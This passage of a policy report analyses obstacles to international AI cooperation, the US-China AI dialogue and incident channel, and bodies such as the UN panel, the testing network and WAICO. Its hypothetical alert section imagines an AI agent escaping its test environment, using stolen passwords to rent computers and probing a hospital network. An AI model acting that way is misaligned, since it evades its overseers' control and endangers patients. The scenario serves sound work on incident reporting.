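Many barriers affect the people who would do the technical work. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, whose former chairman signed one of the international scientists' statements on catastrophic risk, has been on the US Entity List since 2025. Americans can still talk to its staff and share published research, but they generally need a licence to give it controlled technology, which might include a private test for dangerous AI abilities.

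Sanctions over one case can extend to a wider network of firms. In October 2026 the State Department sanctioned five Chinese firms connected to Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer whom a jury had convicted of stealing AI trade secrets. *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex* (2026) reports that they included MiraclePlus, a start-up incubator that had given Ding's company seed money for a stake. Three of the others were linked to MiraclePlus. An American organisation that wanted to work with a young Chinese AI company would now have to check the company's investors as well as its conduct.

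Secrecy limits what governments can share even with friendly countries. The June executive order created a classified benchmark for deciding which models count as dangerous in cyberattacks, and the Energy Department has tested Anthropic's models for nuclear risks in a top-secret setting. The United States gives security clearances almost exclusively to its own citizens, so an Indian or Brazilian tester could not normally see the benchmark. Officials who hold clearances must also report private foreign travel, which may discourage them from informal contact with Chinese experts.

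Travel restrictions make coordination harder. In 2020, the United States barred many Chinese graduate students and researchers with ties to institutions that it believed supported China's "military-civil fusion" strategy. Visa rules can also exclude people from poorer countries when there is no security dispute. In 2018, Canada refused or delayed visas for many African researchers who wanted to attend a leading AI conference in Montreal.

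China's law on foreign non-governmental organisations, in force since 2017, requires them to register with the police and find an official Chinese sponsor, or to file each temporary activity through a Chinese partner. When China detained Michael Kovrig, a Canadian working for the International Crisis Group, in December 2018, a foreign ministry spokesman said the group had not registered. Most Western governments saw his detention, which lasted more than 1,000 days, as retaliation for Canada's arrest of a Huawei executive. The law gave the authorities a ready justification for detaining him, though it was not their main reason.

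India restricts foreign funding more than foreign visitors. Organisations need government permission to receive donations from abroad, and in 2024 the government cancelled the permission of the Centre for Policy Research, one of the country's best-known think tanks. A foreign foundation that wants to support AI safety research in India would do better to check whether a partner has this permission before designing the project.

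Data laws could slow an incident report when speed matters most. China's 2021 Data Security Law forbids organisations to give data stored in China to foreign courts or law enforcement without approval, and exporting "important data" requires a security review. A 2025 American rule restricts giving China large sets of sensitive personal data, including genetic data. Logs from an AI-assisted attack on a hospital or a biology laboratory might contain data that these rules cover.

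Governments could remove many of these obstacles without changing their wider policies. They already exempt some diplomatic and humanitarian work from sanctions, and could do the same for approved safety tests. They could also agree in advance on what an incident report should contain and give named experts multiple-entry visas.

### Which obstacles matter most?

Rivalry over the lead is the most serious obstacle to an agreement that limits frontier training. In the simple race described earlier, a state that does not fear catastrophe enough will race even when it is sure its rival will hold back. Trust between American and Chinese leaders would therefore reduce the rivalry only if they also feared catastrophe enough.

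American opposition to shared authority ranks next, because it would outlast better relations with China. It is a bigger obstacle to a licensing body or a strong G20 institution than to promises between two governments. Governments would also still have different priorities, but negotiators could trade concessions on one issue for concessions on another. Mismatched bureaucracies and legal barriers rank lower for a training limit, because leaders who had agreed on something so difficult could probably also reorganise offices and issue visas.

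For incident alerts, the order of these obstacles is almost the reverse, with institutional capacity mattering more than rivalry. Rivalry has not prevented the United States and China from agreeing on a channel, but a warning is useless if it reaches an office that does not understand it or cannot legally pass it on. Technical limits on verification would also remain however much trust improved, though they matter much more for a training limit than for an alert.

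| Obstacle | Would it remain if trust improved? | China | India, Brazil and the Gulf |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip controls | Partly | Ban on the best chips | Licences for Brazil and the Gulf; any data centre serving Chinese companies may also need one |
| Distillation dispute | Partly, as a commercial quarrel | Six companies accused | Not accused in the advisory |
| US opposition to global governance | Yes | Blocks joint authority | Blocks the bodies where these states would have a vote |
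| Different meanings of safety | Yes | Control and state security | Mostly access and development |
| Bureaucratic mismatch | Yes | Severe | Varies; less of a problem where a small circle decides, as in the Gulf |
| Legal and travel barriers | Some would | Heaviest | Lighter overall, but India restricts foreign funding |

Since India, Brazil and the Gulf states face fewer of these obstacles, Western governments could work with them on testing and incident reporting without waiting for relations with China to improve. The main risk is that Washington treats them mainly as places where chips might be diverted. Brazil now needs licences because of what Chinese companies might do there, and it has less reason to help enforce American rules if those rules burden its own companies.

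## What have the United States and China agreed so far?

By early December 2026, the American and Chinese governments had agreed to hold a dialogue on AI and to set up a channel for warning each other of serious incidents. They had not said publicly which incidents would count or who would receive the warnings. These promises came out of seven meetings in three years, during which almost all the officials involved changed.

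### Three meetings under Biden

Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Woodside, near San Francisco, on 15 November 2023. They agreed that their governments should discuss the risks of advanced AI, but set no date or agenda. They also restored contact between their armed forces, which China had cut back the year before to protest an American politician's visit to Taiwan.

The first talks on AI took place in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Tarun Chhabra of the White House and Seth Center of the State Department, both technology specialists, led the American delegation. Yang Tao, who ran the foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania, led the Chinese one. His position suited him to criticise American policy, but he had no authority over the testing or release of Chinese models. The Americans raised China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese objected to American restrictions on their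 technology. The two sides issued no joint statement and announced no second round.

Biden and Xi met again in Lima on 16 November 2024 and affirmed that people should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments published this commitment. It covers only the decision to launch, not the warning systems that inform it, and neither side can verify the other's compliance. It also required little change, since neither government was known to want a machine to make that decision. Biden left office nine weeks later, and the AI dialogue lapsed.

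### From Beijing to Shenzhen

Donald Trump revived the subject when he visited Beijing in May 2026. The two delegations discussed limits on AI, Lawder (2026) reported in *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two sides would set up a protocol of best practices to keep criminals and other non-state groups from exploiting the most powerful models. After the visit, the two governments agreed to hold an official dialogue, according to Guancha's *美财长大放厥词* (2026), an article critical of Bessent.

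Bessent told an audience in New York in June that China was willing to talk because the United States was ahead. If he is right, China's interest should fade as its models catch up, so Washington has reason to settle the terms soon. Xiaomeng Lu's explanation is that Chinese officials take the dangers more seriously as their own models approach the frontier, which would mean that China's interest should grow. Both explanations can be partly true, and whether China's interest fades or grows as it releases its next few models may show which matters more.

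The dialogue began on 20 September in Manhattan, where Bessent and the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, met Vice Premier He Lifeng and the trade negotiator Li Chenggang at JPMorgan's headquarters. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes Bessent's proposal that each government notify the other of AI incidents serious enough to threaten national security. Bessent presented this as a means of communication, well short of a treaty. Greer said that chip controls were not up for negotiation. Li called the talks "not bad" but did not say whether China accepted the proposal.

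Four days later China's commerce ministry described the meeting as the first AI dialogue under the two countries' trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). These talks involved more senior officials than Geneva. He Lifeng far outranks a department head and can take a proposal to Xi, just as Bessent can take one to Trump. But the four officials named were economic negotiators, and none of them tests models or investigates cyberattacks. Including AI in trade talks also means that a quarrel over tariffs could interrupt the AI dialogue.

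Xi was in Washington from 23 to 25 September. On the last day, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) noted in *Before the first AI crisis* that the summit had ended without a formal AI agreement. A few hours later, the White House published a fact sheet announcing the dialogue and the incident channel, and Beijing confirmed both the next day. The two governments also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication between their armed forces, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026).

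The armed forces were the first to act. Their working group on crisis communication met in Washington on 2 and 3 November to discuss how to avoid misunderstanding and miscalculation, according to Global Times' *Chinese and US defense establishments maintain coordination on dialogues at different levels* (2026). This was the group's fourth meeting, so it already had some routine, unlike the AI dialogue.

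In a speech in New York on 10 November about relations with China, Bessent said he expected the two governments to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping people in command of them. He had promised a protocol on best practices six months earlier, though for a somewhat different purpose, and he still spoke of such exchanges as future plans. Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

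Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a summit of Asian and Pacific leaders. The next day Bessent said they had agreed that people should always take part in military decisions that use AI.

### Was there a separate dialogue in November?

In the September agreement, the two governments promised to hold another round of the AI dialogue in November. As of 5 December, there was no public report of a separate session. Bessent had said that the Shenzhen meeting would advance the dialogue, so the two governments may count the presidents' conversation there as the promised round. Or officials may have held a separate session without announcing it.

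Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), an opinion article by the law professor Gilad Abiri, appeared five days after Shenzhen. A caption in the article still described the next dialogue as planned for November. This is weak evidence that no separate round had taken place before the article appeared, because the caption may have been out of date. The article does not discuss the results of any such round.

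Two presidents can endorse a principle in a short conversation, but they are unlikely to decide which server logs an alert should include. A person involved on the Chinese side had said that there was too little time in September for such details, and that the two governments planned to work on them in November. If officials never held that session, the governments may have promised the channel without setting it up.

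Trump and Xi are due to meet for the fourth time in 2026 at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. They have to decide on tariff cuts and the future of their trade truce, which they extended by two months in September and which should now run out around 10 January. This will leave them less time to discuss AI.

### How the two accounts differ

The two sides' September statements are almost identical, and *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes them together. Their accounts differed much more after Shenzhen.

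| Subject | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the dialogue | Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | AI Dialogue |
| Next exchange | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| Purpose | Exchange views on risks and benefits | The same |
| Warnings | A channel for SI incidents | A channel for AI incidents |
| Human control, after Shenzhen | Trump and Xi agreed that people must take part in military decisions | Xi called for AI to remain under human control |

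The difference in names could cause trouble. Stan reports that Trump and Xi agreed to use "super intelligence", yet the Chinese statement uses "artificial intelligence" throughout. If officials understood the American term as researchers do, they would have nothing to report through the channel today. A written procedure would need to cover existing models explicitly.

The disagreement over Shenzhen is more serious. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports Xi as saying that the two countries should communicate and coordinate to guard against AI's safety risks. It presents this as Xi's proposal and does not mention military decisions. It does record a joint decision on another subject, a plan for building stable relations, so Xinhua distinguished what the two sides agreed from what Xi wanted.

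In the interview that AsiaOne reports, Bessent first applied the military agreement to "any military decisions" and then only to major military actions. The broader version would cover a drone choosing a target or a ship's defences firing at a missile, while the narrower one might cover only the order to start an attack, which commanders would give even without the agreement. He also spoke of people being "involved", which would include a soldier who has little control because he has only two seconds to approve a machine's recommendation.

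Chinese summaries of leaders' meetings often leave things out, so Xinhua's omission does not prove that Bessent was wrong. Xi may have agreed in conversation but not wanted to publish a military commitment, or Bessent may have read a specific promise into a general remark. Until one of the governments publishes a text, the claimed commitment is best described as an oral understanding reported by one side. The Lima commitment on nuclear weapons is much firmer because both sides published it.

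The two governments also disagree about where the dialogue should lead. A Chinese foreign ministry spokesman was asked in September whether it was a sufficient framework for governing AI globally. He said the United Nations should be the main channel, but that China was also willing to keep talking to Washington, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S* (2026). American officials reject global governance of AI, so for them the dialogue is closer to an alternative to it than a first step towards it.

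### What the incident channel lacks

Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) mentions the channel in a single sentence, and the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) is just as brief about it. In November, Bessent added that the channel should be direct and carry prompt alerts about serious incidents involving a country's own models, according to Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026).

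The public statements leave out most of what an official would need to use the channel. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) points out that they do not say who would staff it or what would happen after an alert. Governments sometimes keep such procedures secret, so the two countries may have written procedures that they have not announced. But companies would need to know the threshold for an alert, because they would usually be the first to notice that something had gone wrong.

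The Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident, which both China and the United States have joined, shows what a more complete arrangement looks like. States adopted it five months after the Chernobyl explosion of April 1986, about which the Soviet Union had said nothing publicly for two days, until Swedish monitors had detected the radiation. Under the convention, a government must report at once what happened, when and where if a release of radioactive material has crossed or may cross a border and could affect another state's safety. Each government must also keep a contact point available at all hours.

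An AI channel might also copy a gap in the convention, which does not require states to report accidents with nuclear weapons, although the nuclear powers said they would do so voluntarily. China and the United States would probably want a similar exception for military AI, where a misunderstanding could be most dangerous. An AI channel would have no equivalent of the Swedish monitors either. Radiation reveals that an accident has happened somewhere, but the activity of a model that has escaped from a laboratory may look like an ordinary hacker's.

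### A hypothetical alert

Suppose that at 9 a.m. on a Saturday, when it is 8 p.m. on Friday in Washington, engineers at a Chinese company discover that an AI agent has left its test environment. It has used stolen passwords to rent computers in Ohio and is looking for weaknesses in an American hospital's network.

The company first has to decide whether this counts as an incident. Nobody has been hurt, and the hospital is working normally. If the two governments had adopted the OECD's definition of a serious incident, which requires harm or disruption, the company could wait until the hospital's systems failed. If they had agreed on a list of events that included an escape from a laboratory, it would have to report immediately. The American proposal of September referred to threats to national security, so whether the company had to report would be open to dispute.

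The delay could be harmful. If the agent started with one copy of itself and the number doubled every three hours, there would be four copies after six hours, the deadline India sets for reporting cyber incidents, and 256 after a day. Real growth would depend on how many computers the agent could rent, but a small problem might become a large one while a company spent the weekend consulting its lawyers.

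Next, the Chinese government needs an American official to call. The US Treasury led the talks, but it can't trace the attack or shut down the computers in Ohio. That official must be able to reach the cyber agencies, the FBI and the cloud company on a Friday night. Answering is also a political choice. When the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, the American defence secretary asked to speak to his Chinese counterpart, who declined, even though the two defence ministries had had a telephone line since 2008.

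The message would also need to include the addresses of the rented computers, the stolen accounts and a description of what the agent was trying to do. Telling the Americans only that a Chinese AI system had caused an incident would alarm them without helping them. The company might resist sharing details that revealed how its model worked, and China's rules on exporting data could require an official review. The two governments could avoid these problems by approving a standard form in advance.

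The Americans would then have to decide whether to believe the alert. It might be honest, but a government that had launched a cyberattack could also send a false alert as an excuse. American investigators would want the company's logs to check the story, and China might refuse to provide them. The public agreement gives neither side a right to ask questions or a duty to report again once the agent is under control.

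The last problem is that Washington could use the information against the company. If it used the alert to justify sanctions, the next Chinese company in that position would have good reason to keep quiet. Without excusing the harm, the two governments could promise to keep alerts confidential for a fixed period and not to treat a prompt report as grounds for punishment in itself.

Even with these gaps, a warning would be better than none. If the Americans discovered Chinese software attacking a hospital and had received no warning, they might reasonably conclude that China had ordered the attack. A vague message from a senior Chinese official could at least give them a reason to investigate before retaliating.

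The example assumes that China knows whose agent it is. If a group in a third country downloaded Kimi K3, modified it and lost control of the result, China might learn of the attack later than the United States. It is unclear whether that would count as an incident involving one of China's models, and the question will come up often if Chinese companies keep publishing their models' weights. The country where the group was working is not part of the channel.

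### Coordination or communication?

The public record shows little coordination between the United States and China so far. The two governments have communicated about AI and promised a weak form of coordination, but neither has publicly changed its conduct. Exchanging views is not coordination, but alerts would be, because each government would be doing something it otherwise might not, in return for the same from the other. Shared testing practices would also count if they led a laboratory or an agency to change its tests.

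Communication can be valuable by itself. The hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963 didn't limit weapons, but leaders on both sides used it in 1967 to avoid a clash during the war between Israel and its neighbours. A similar channel for AI could prevent a mistaken retaliation. It would not slow a race, though, since both sides could keep the channel open and still train more capable models as fast as they like.

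The arrangement may also be fragile. Bessent said in November that the relationship between Trump and Xi now defines relations between their countries. That explains how the two governments moved from a first discussion to an announced channel within a week, but it also means the effort could easily stop, as the Geneva dialogue did. Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, is more hopeful. He told the Associated Press that the emphasis on working-level contacts and crisis management suggests an effort to make stability more durable.

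The two governments could make progress by publishing a list of reportable incidents, naming the offices on each side and running an exercise with an invented alert. None of these steps would require either government to trust the other's intentions or reveal much about its own models. If even these steps proved too difficult, there would be little reason to expect an agreement on training.

### What the next talks could cover

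Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, has published the most detailed public agenda. Its article *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* suggests starting with a shared classification of risks, including which kinds of model behaviour count as a severe loss of control. The two sides would then agree which incidents to report, how quickly, what information to share and what happens if one of them fails to report. The article also proposes giving other countries a voice.

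This is close to the list of gaps in the incident channel, so at least some people close to the Chinese government see the same problems as the critics. The hardest item is the penalty for failing to report. A government can prove this failure only if it discovers the incident independently, and by then it may care more about the damage than the broken promise.

Jerry McNerney, a California state senator, told Yuyuan Tantian that his state could begin to build trust while the federal government moved more slowly. California cannot sign a treaty with China, but it has a legal definition of a "critical safety incident", which both national governments lack. Senate Bill 53, as passed in 2025, requires large frontier developers to report these incidents, which include some cases of loss of control, within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. Negotiators could borrow the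 definition, but 15 days would be far too slow in the example above.

Alerts work only after something has gone wrong. Abiri's article proposes that the two countries next discuss what a developer must do before releasing a powerful system. Bessent is also interested in testing before release, but he spoke of exchanging practices rather than the obligations Abiri proposes. The American government opposes mandatory licensing at home, so the two countries are more likely to agree on which tests are worth running than to make them compulsory.

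In *Promising Topics for US–China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (2025), Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues looked for common ground in more than 40 government policies and company documents from the two countries, which they read in the original languages. Using categories adapted from an existing archive of AI rules, they compared the risks and preferred ways of governing AI set out in the documents. They found strong or moderate overlap on several subjects, including algorithmic transparency, system reliability, consultation with a wide range of groups and the use of AI to improve safety.

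These are reasonable opening subjects because negotiators on each side could point to their own government's documents. But similar wording can hide disagreement. Both countries may call for transparent algorithms when one means telling consumers how an app ranks prices and the other means showing a regulator how a model was trained. Agreement is also easiest where little is at stake. A dialogue limited to such subjects might go well but leave out hacking, biological weapons and loss of control, the dangers that most require the two governments to cooperate.

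Graham Webster and Ryan Hass addressed this choice in a roadmap that the Brookings Institution published in January 2024, before the Geneva talks. They recommended discussing military uses of AI and keeping to subjects on which progress was realistic. Their advice also fits the situation after Shenzhen. The two governments could write down what Bessent says the presidents agreed, starting with a short list of military actions that always need a human decision. An order to attack a satellite or a nuclear command centre would be an obvious choice for the list, because a machine's mistake there could start a nuclear war. The governments could leave defensive systems that must fire within seconds for a later round.

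## Which intergovernmental bodies could bring emerging powers in?

The new channel between Washington and Beijing does not include India, Brazil or the Gulf states, although a lasting limit on AI training would need their help. Ten other bodies and meetings might give them a role. How useful each could be depends on who its members are, what it has the authority to decide, how much technical expertise it has, whether it deals with extreme risks, and whether both the United States and China take part.

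### The United Nations

The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is open to all 193 UN member states. It first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, with companies, researchers and campaigners also present. The General Assembly gave it no power to make rules. Tanner and colleagues report that the Assembly has authorised only one more session, in New York in May 2027.

A meeting of this size has little time for any single danger, since five-minute speeches from every state would alone take 16 hours. Safe AI was one of four themes, alongside AI's opportunities, the gap between rich and poor countries, and human rights. The United States sent a senior adviser from the White House science office, who talked about adoption and economic growth. Some participants in a later Brookings discussion still saw the meeting as the first real chance for developing countries to influence AI governance, while others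 found it too abstract.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI supplies the Dialogue with evidence. It has a three-year remit and 40 members from all five UN regions. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa chair it. The General Assembly appointed the members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay voting against.

The panel found in its first report that the United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China about 15%. It also found that the capacity of AI agents to carry out software tasks doubles every four to seven months, while reliable ways of controlling them lag behind. At that rate, capacity grows three- to eightfold between annual reports. The panel will publish shorter briefs in between, but the planned subjects are the environment, child safety and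 how well governance measures work, so it may not cover loss of control until the next full report.

The chairs refused to recommend policies because they thought recommendations would politicise the evidence. Leaving them out makes it easier for rival governments to accept the same facts, but also makes it easier for those governments not to act.

At a summit on AI safety in Barbados on 23 November 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres urged states to develop, within a year, a framework for managing AI risks with independent oversight, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). He also asked for more openness about serious incidents and near misses. The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026) adds that countries could start by agreeing on safety measures, a testing regime and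 basic requirements for oversight. A day later, he told the Security Council that the framework should include common baselines for frontier systems and common methods to evaluate and verify risks, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026).

The timetable is very tight. In August the international lawyer Magliveras (2026) wrote that nobody at the UN was discussing a treaty to regulate AI and that the UN's existing AI initiatives could not produce binding law. Guterres leaves office on 31 December, so his successor will have to take up the call, and the Dialogue meets only once before the deadline. The General Assembly could start negotiations by majority vote, with no state able to veto them, but a framework without the United States would leave out most frontier developers. The Security Council can bind every state, but the United States, China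 and Russia can each veto its resolutions.

The Barbados summit gives some reason to think that small and developing countries, even when they want access to AI, would not turn every safety negotiation into one about aid. Prime Minister Mia Mottley said participants had urged support for an international initiative to keep frontier AI under human control. They also asked for shared regional pools of AI chips. However, endorsing an initiative is easier than accepting the burdens it would impose.

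### The International AI Safety Report

The *International AI Safety Report* began at the Bletchley summit and covers the capabilities and risks of general-purpose AI, a narrower subject than the UN panel's. Bengio chairs both. More than 30 countries and international organisations back the 2026 edition, including the European Union, the OECD and the UN. The United States supported the first edition, in January 2025, but not this one.

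Six of the eight emerging powers nominated advisers to the 2026 edition, so those six have a closer formal connection to it than the United States does. The advisers cannot block its conclusions, so a government can take part without having to defend every sentence at home.

There is some evidence that the report affects policy. Participants in the Brookings discussion said that its three categories of risk (misuse, malfunctions and systemic risks) appear in Chinese AI law and guide Chinese work on tracking risks. Shared categories would save two governments' officials some time in defining an incident, though the governments might still not be equally worried about the risks.

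The two scientific bodies overlap, and states with few AI experts may struggle to staff both, but their backing differs enough to justify keeping them separate for now. The UN panel can claim to address every country, while the Safety Report can go deeper into hacking, biological weapons and loss of control. Either could also continue if the other ended, for example if the UN panel lost its mandate after three years.

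### From Bletchley to Geneva

The summits that produced the Safety Report have since become much larger and less focused on safety. The attendance figures in the table come from *What got lost in the global AI summit circuit?* (Alanoca and Okolo, 2026).

| Summit | Theme | Participants | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | Safety | 100 | Declaration on frontier risks; plan for the Safety Report |
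| Seoul, May 2024 | Safety, innovation and inclusion | No figure | Companies' pledges to publish safety frameworks |
| Paris, February 2025 | Action | Over 1,000 | Declaration that the United States and Britain did not sign |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | Impact | 600,000 | Declaration with 91 endorsements |

The Bletchley summit was small, but all of the eight emerging powers considered here except Russia and South Africa joined its declaration. The New Delhi summit was the first in the series held in a developing country and the first that people could attend without an invitation.

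The New Delhi declaration drew endorsements from 91 countries and organisations, including the United States and China. It emphasises respect for national sovereignty, open-source AI, energy efficiency and affordable internet connections, according to Telangana Today's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact*. Almost any government could sign such a text without changing its behaviour.

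Alanoca and Okolo see the New Delhi summit as continuing the Paris summit's move away from governance and safety and towards innovation and national champions. They also dispute that its size made it inclusive. Executives from the largest AI companies featured prominently on the programme, while civil society groups had marginal roles. The dates clashed with the Lunar New Year and the start of Ramadan, which made it harder for people from China and many Muslim countries to attend. Discussions of safety continued mostly at side events.

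Geneva will host the next summit in 2027. Each host largely sets the agenda, so Switzerland could bring safety back, but the following host could drop it. The series has no permanent staff to check whether governments and companies kept the promises they made at earlier summits. It works best for starting projects that others continue, as the Bletchley summit did with the Safety Report.

### The network of testing institutes

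Government bodies that test AI have their own group, which began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. In December 2025 its members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. At that point it had ten members: Australia, Britain, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States.

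This network has more practical skill in testing models than any other body considered here. Its members have tested models together in languages including Mandarin, Kiswahili and Telugu, which can expose safeguards that work well only in English. It cannot stop a company from releasing a model, but its methods can influence regulators who can.

None of the eight emerging powers was among the ten members. India would be the easiest to add, because it already has a safety institute and good relations with most of the members. Brazil and the UAE could join particular tests before they had full institutes. China would be much harder to add, because American officials would worry about revealing sensitive tests, and Chinese officials would worry about what foreign testers might learn from Chinese models.

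China has started to organise testers too. At a Geneva summit of the International Telecommunication Union (ITU) in July 2026, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state body that certifies models, launched an initiative to pool tests and benchmarks worldwide. The ITU is a UN agency that sets technical standards, and both the United States and China are members. If the two groups develop separately, a model could pass in Shanghai and fail in London, and nobody would know whether the tests or the judgements differed.

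Countries could use an open-weight model to compare their testing methods without exposing secrets. British, Indian and Chinese testers could all download Kimi K3, ask it the same 1,000 questions and publish how they scored the answers. If the British recorded dangerous answers to 80 questions and the Chinese to 30, they could examine the questions on which they disagreed. They would have to leave out the most sensitive questions about weapons, but could still learn whether their methods were compatible. The ITU could then publish the parts they agreed on as a standard.

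### BRICS, the G20 and Western-led groups

BRICS has the best coverage of emerging powers. Seven of the eight are members, and it has also invited Saudi Arabia, whose status remains unclear. In 2025 its leaders adopted a joint statement on AI governance that gave the UN the central role. The group has no AI testers and no secretariat, and it decides by consensus. It can help members agree on a position before a UN vote, but even that may be difficult because India and China are both members.

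The G20 includes the United States, China and every other emerging power on the list except the UAE. Its members account for most of the world's economy, so their support could matter even without a treaty. But the G20 has no technical staff, and the American government, which holds the presidency in 2026, opposes new AI rules and oversight bodies. It also announced in late 2025 that it would not invite South Africa to the Miami summit, which shows how much a host can do to exclude even a full member. Britain, which takes over in 2027, is more interested in AI testing, but the United States will still be able to block a consensus.

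The OECD's Global Partnership on AI is smaller and more technical. It combined with the OECD's own AI work in 2024, and its members include India and Brazil. OECD (2026) reports that Saudi Arabia and Malta have joined, and that members want to expand "on the basis of shared values". Those values come from the OECD's AI principles, so China is unlikely to join.

The partnership's most useful contribution could be common definitions. The G7's Hiroshima Process now encourages companies to use the OECD's classification of AI incidents when they report on their safety practices. Brazil or India could adopt the same classification without joining the G7, which would help governments compare reports. However, G7 leaders did not mention the Hiroshima Process in the texts of their June 2026 summit.

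Six countries, including France and Canada, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security of 9 November 2026 alongside ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). The signatories promise to share alerts about serious incidents and to allow outside testing "where appropriate". The Call sets no deadlines or common limits on risk, and neither the United States nor China signed it. The companies give it a link to frontier laboratories that most of the other groups lack, but they can decide for themselves when a test is appropriate.

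### How WAICO works

The World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization is China's main attempt to build an international AI institution. Premier Li Qiang proposed it in July 2025, and 29 countries signed the founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. Eight more signed over the following weeks. According to Xinhua, the Chinese foreign ministry said on 9 November that there were 38 founding members.

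China's legislature ratified the agreement on 6 November, according to Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026), and the foreign ministry said China was the first member to do so. The agreement takes effect after three ratifications, so it then needed two more. WAICO therefore had a signed agreement and a growing list of members, but was not yet a working organisation.

According to Magliveras's article-by-article review, the agreement covers only civilian AI and creates a Council and a Secretariat. Every member has a seat on the Council, which makes decisions, elects a chair each year and can set up working groups. The Secretariat carries out the Council's decisions. Any state may apply to join, subject to the Council's approval, and a member can leave after giving at least a year's notice.

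The Council tries to decide by consensus. If that fails, it can vote, provided at least two-thirds of members attend. A proposal passes if two-thirds of those voting support it. With 38 members, 26 would have to attend, and 18 of them could carry a decision if all 26 voted. China has no veto and could be outvoted.

Magliveras worries about the organisation's first months because it could begin with only three members. Two would be enough for a meeting, and Magliveras calculates that one vote could carry a decision, though this is true only if the other member abstained. The concern is still reasonable, since two or three early members could settle procedures that dozens of later ones would inherit.

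Money may give China more influence than its single vote does. Members will pay according to a scale based on the Universal Postal Union's, which sorts countries into ten contribution classes, plus one for the least developed. WAICO may also accept money from companies, individuals and other governments if the Council agrees and the gift does not distort WAICO's purposes. It can also earn income from projects. A Chinese AI company could therefore help pay for a programme that advises ministries on which models to use, though the Council would have to decide whether the gift distorted WAICO's purposes.

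WAICO has three priorities, according to *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*, a briefing from SESEC, a European project that monitors Chinese standards. WAICO will train people and widen access to AI, match countries that need AI with suppliers, and support the UN's work. For example, Zambia's agriculture ministry might ask for help identifying crop diseases, and WAICO could put it in touch with a company that had a suitable model.

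Xi Jinping has offered developing countries 5,000 training places over five years, along with regional cooperation centres and an AI weather-warning system. If the other 37 members split all the places evenly, each would get about 27 a year. That could help a small regulator in Togo but would hardly be noticeable in Brazil.

### Who joined and who stayed out

Five of the eight emerging powers have signed: China, Russia, Brazil, Indonesia and South Africa. India, Saudi Arabia and the UAE are not on SESEC's list of the first 37 members, which does include Pakistan, Vietnam, Kenya, Ethiopia and Serbia. SESEC cites a Chinese estimate that the 37 members have nearly half of the world's land and people, though China alone accounts for roughly two-fifths of the members' population.

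India sent officials to the Shanghai conference but did not sign, so it is the only founding BRICS member outside WAICO. *China's WAICO and the Contest to Shape the Global AI Order*, in India's World, links the decision to poor relations between India and China and to concern about Chinese influence over critical technology. *The geopolitics of AI* (2026), in The Week, suggests that India may also have wanted to avoid a body that looks like an alternative to Western AI governance. Both explanations come from commentators and may not cover all of the government's reasons.

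In 2025, before WAICO existed, an Indian official described a different approach, in which India could press for international norms without becoming a member, according to Outlook Business' *India Signals Cautious Backing for China’s Global AI Body*. This may become harder to sustain because Beijing wants to expand WAICO through BRICS and the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation, a security and economic group. India belongs to both, so it may end up responding to WAICO's proposals there.

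The Gulf's largest AI investors have reason to be cautious about joining WAICO because they need American licences for advanced chips. Saudi Arabia joined the OECD partnership in the same year that it stayed out of WAICO. But governments do not always have to choose. Kazakhstan joined Pax Silica, the American-led supply-chain group, in June and signed the WAICO agreement in July. Brazil, Senegal and Serbia belong to both WAICO and the OECD partnership. Governments seem to be collecting memberships while joining commits them to little, so signing the WAICO agreement is weak evidence of support for Chinese policy.

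### A voice for excluded states, or a vehicle for Chinese standards?

WAICO's supporters say it gives a voice to countries that others have ignored. Guterres attended the signing and called WAICO a natural development of China's earlier proposals, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). "Every nation needs a seat at the table," he said. The argument has some force, because most WAICO members belong neither to the OECD partnership nor to the network of testers and had little influence over the summits before New Delhi.

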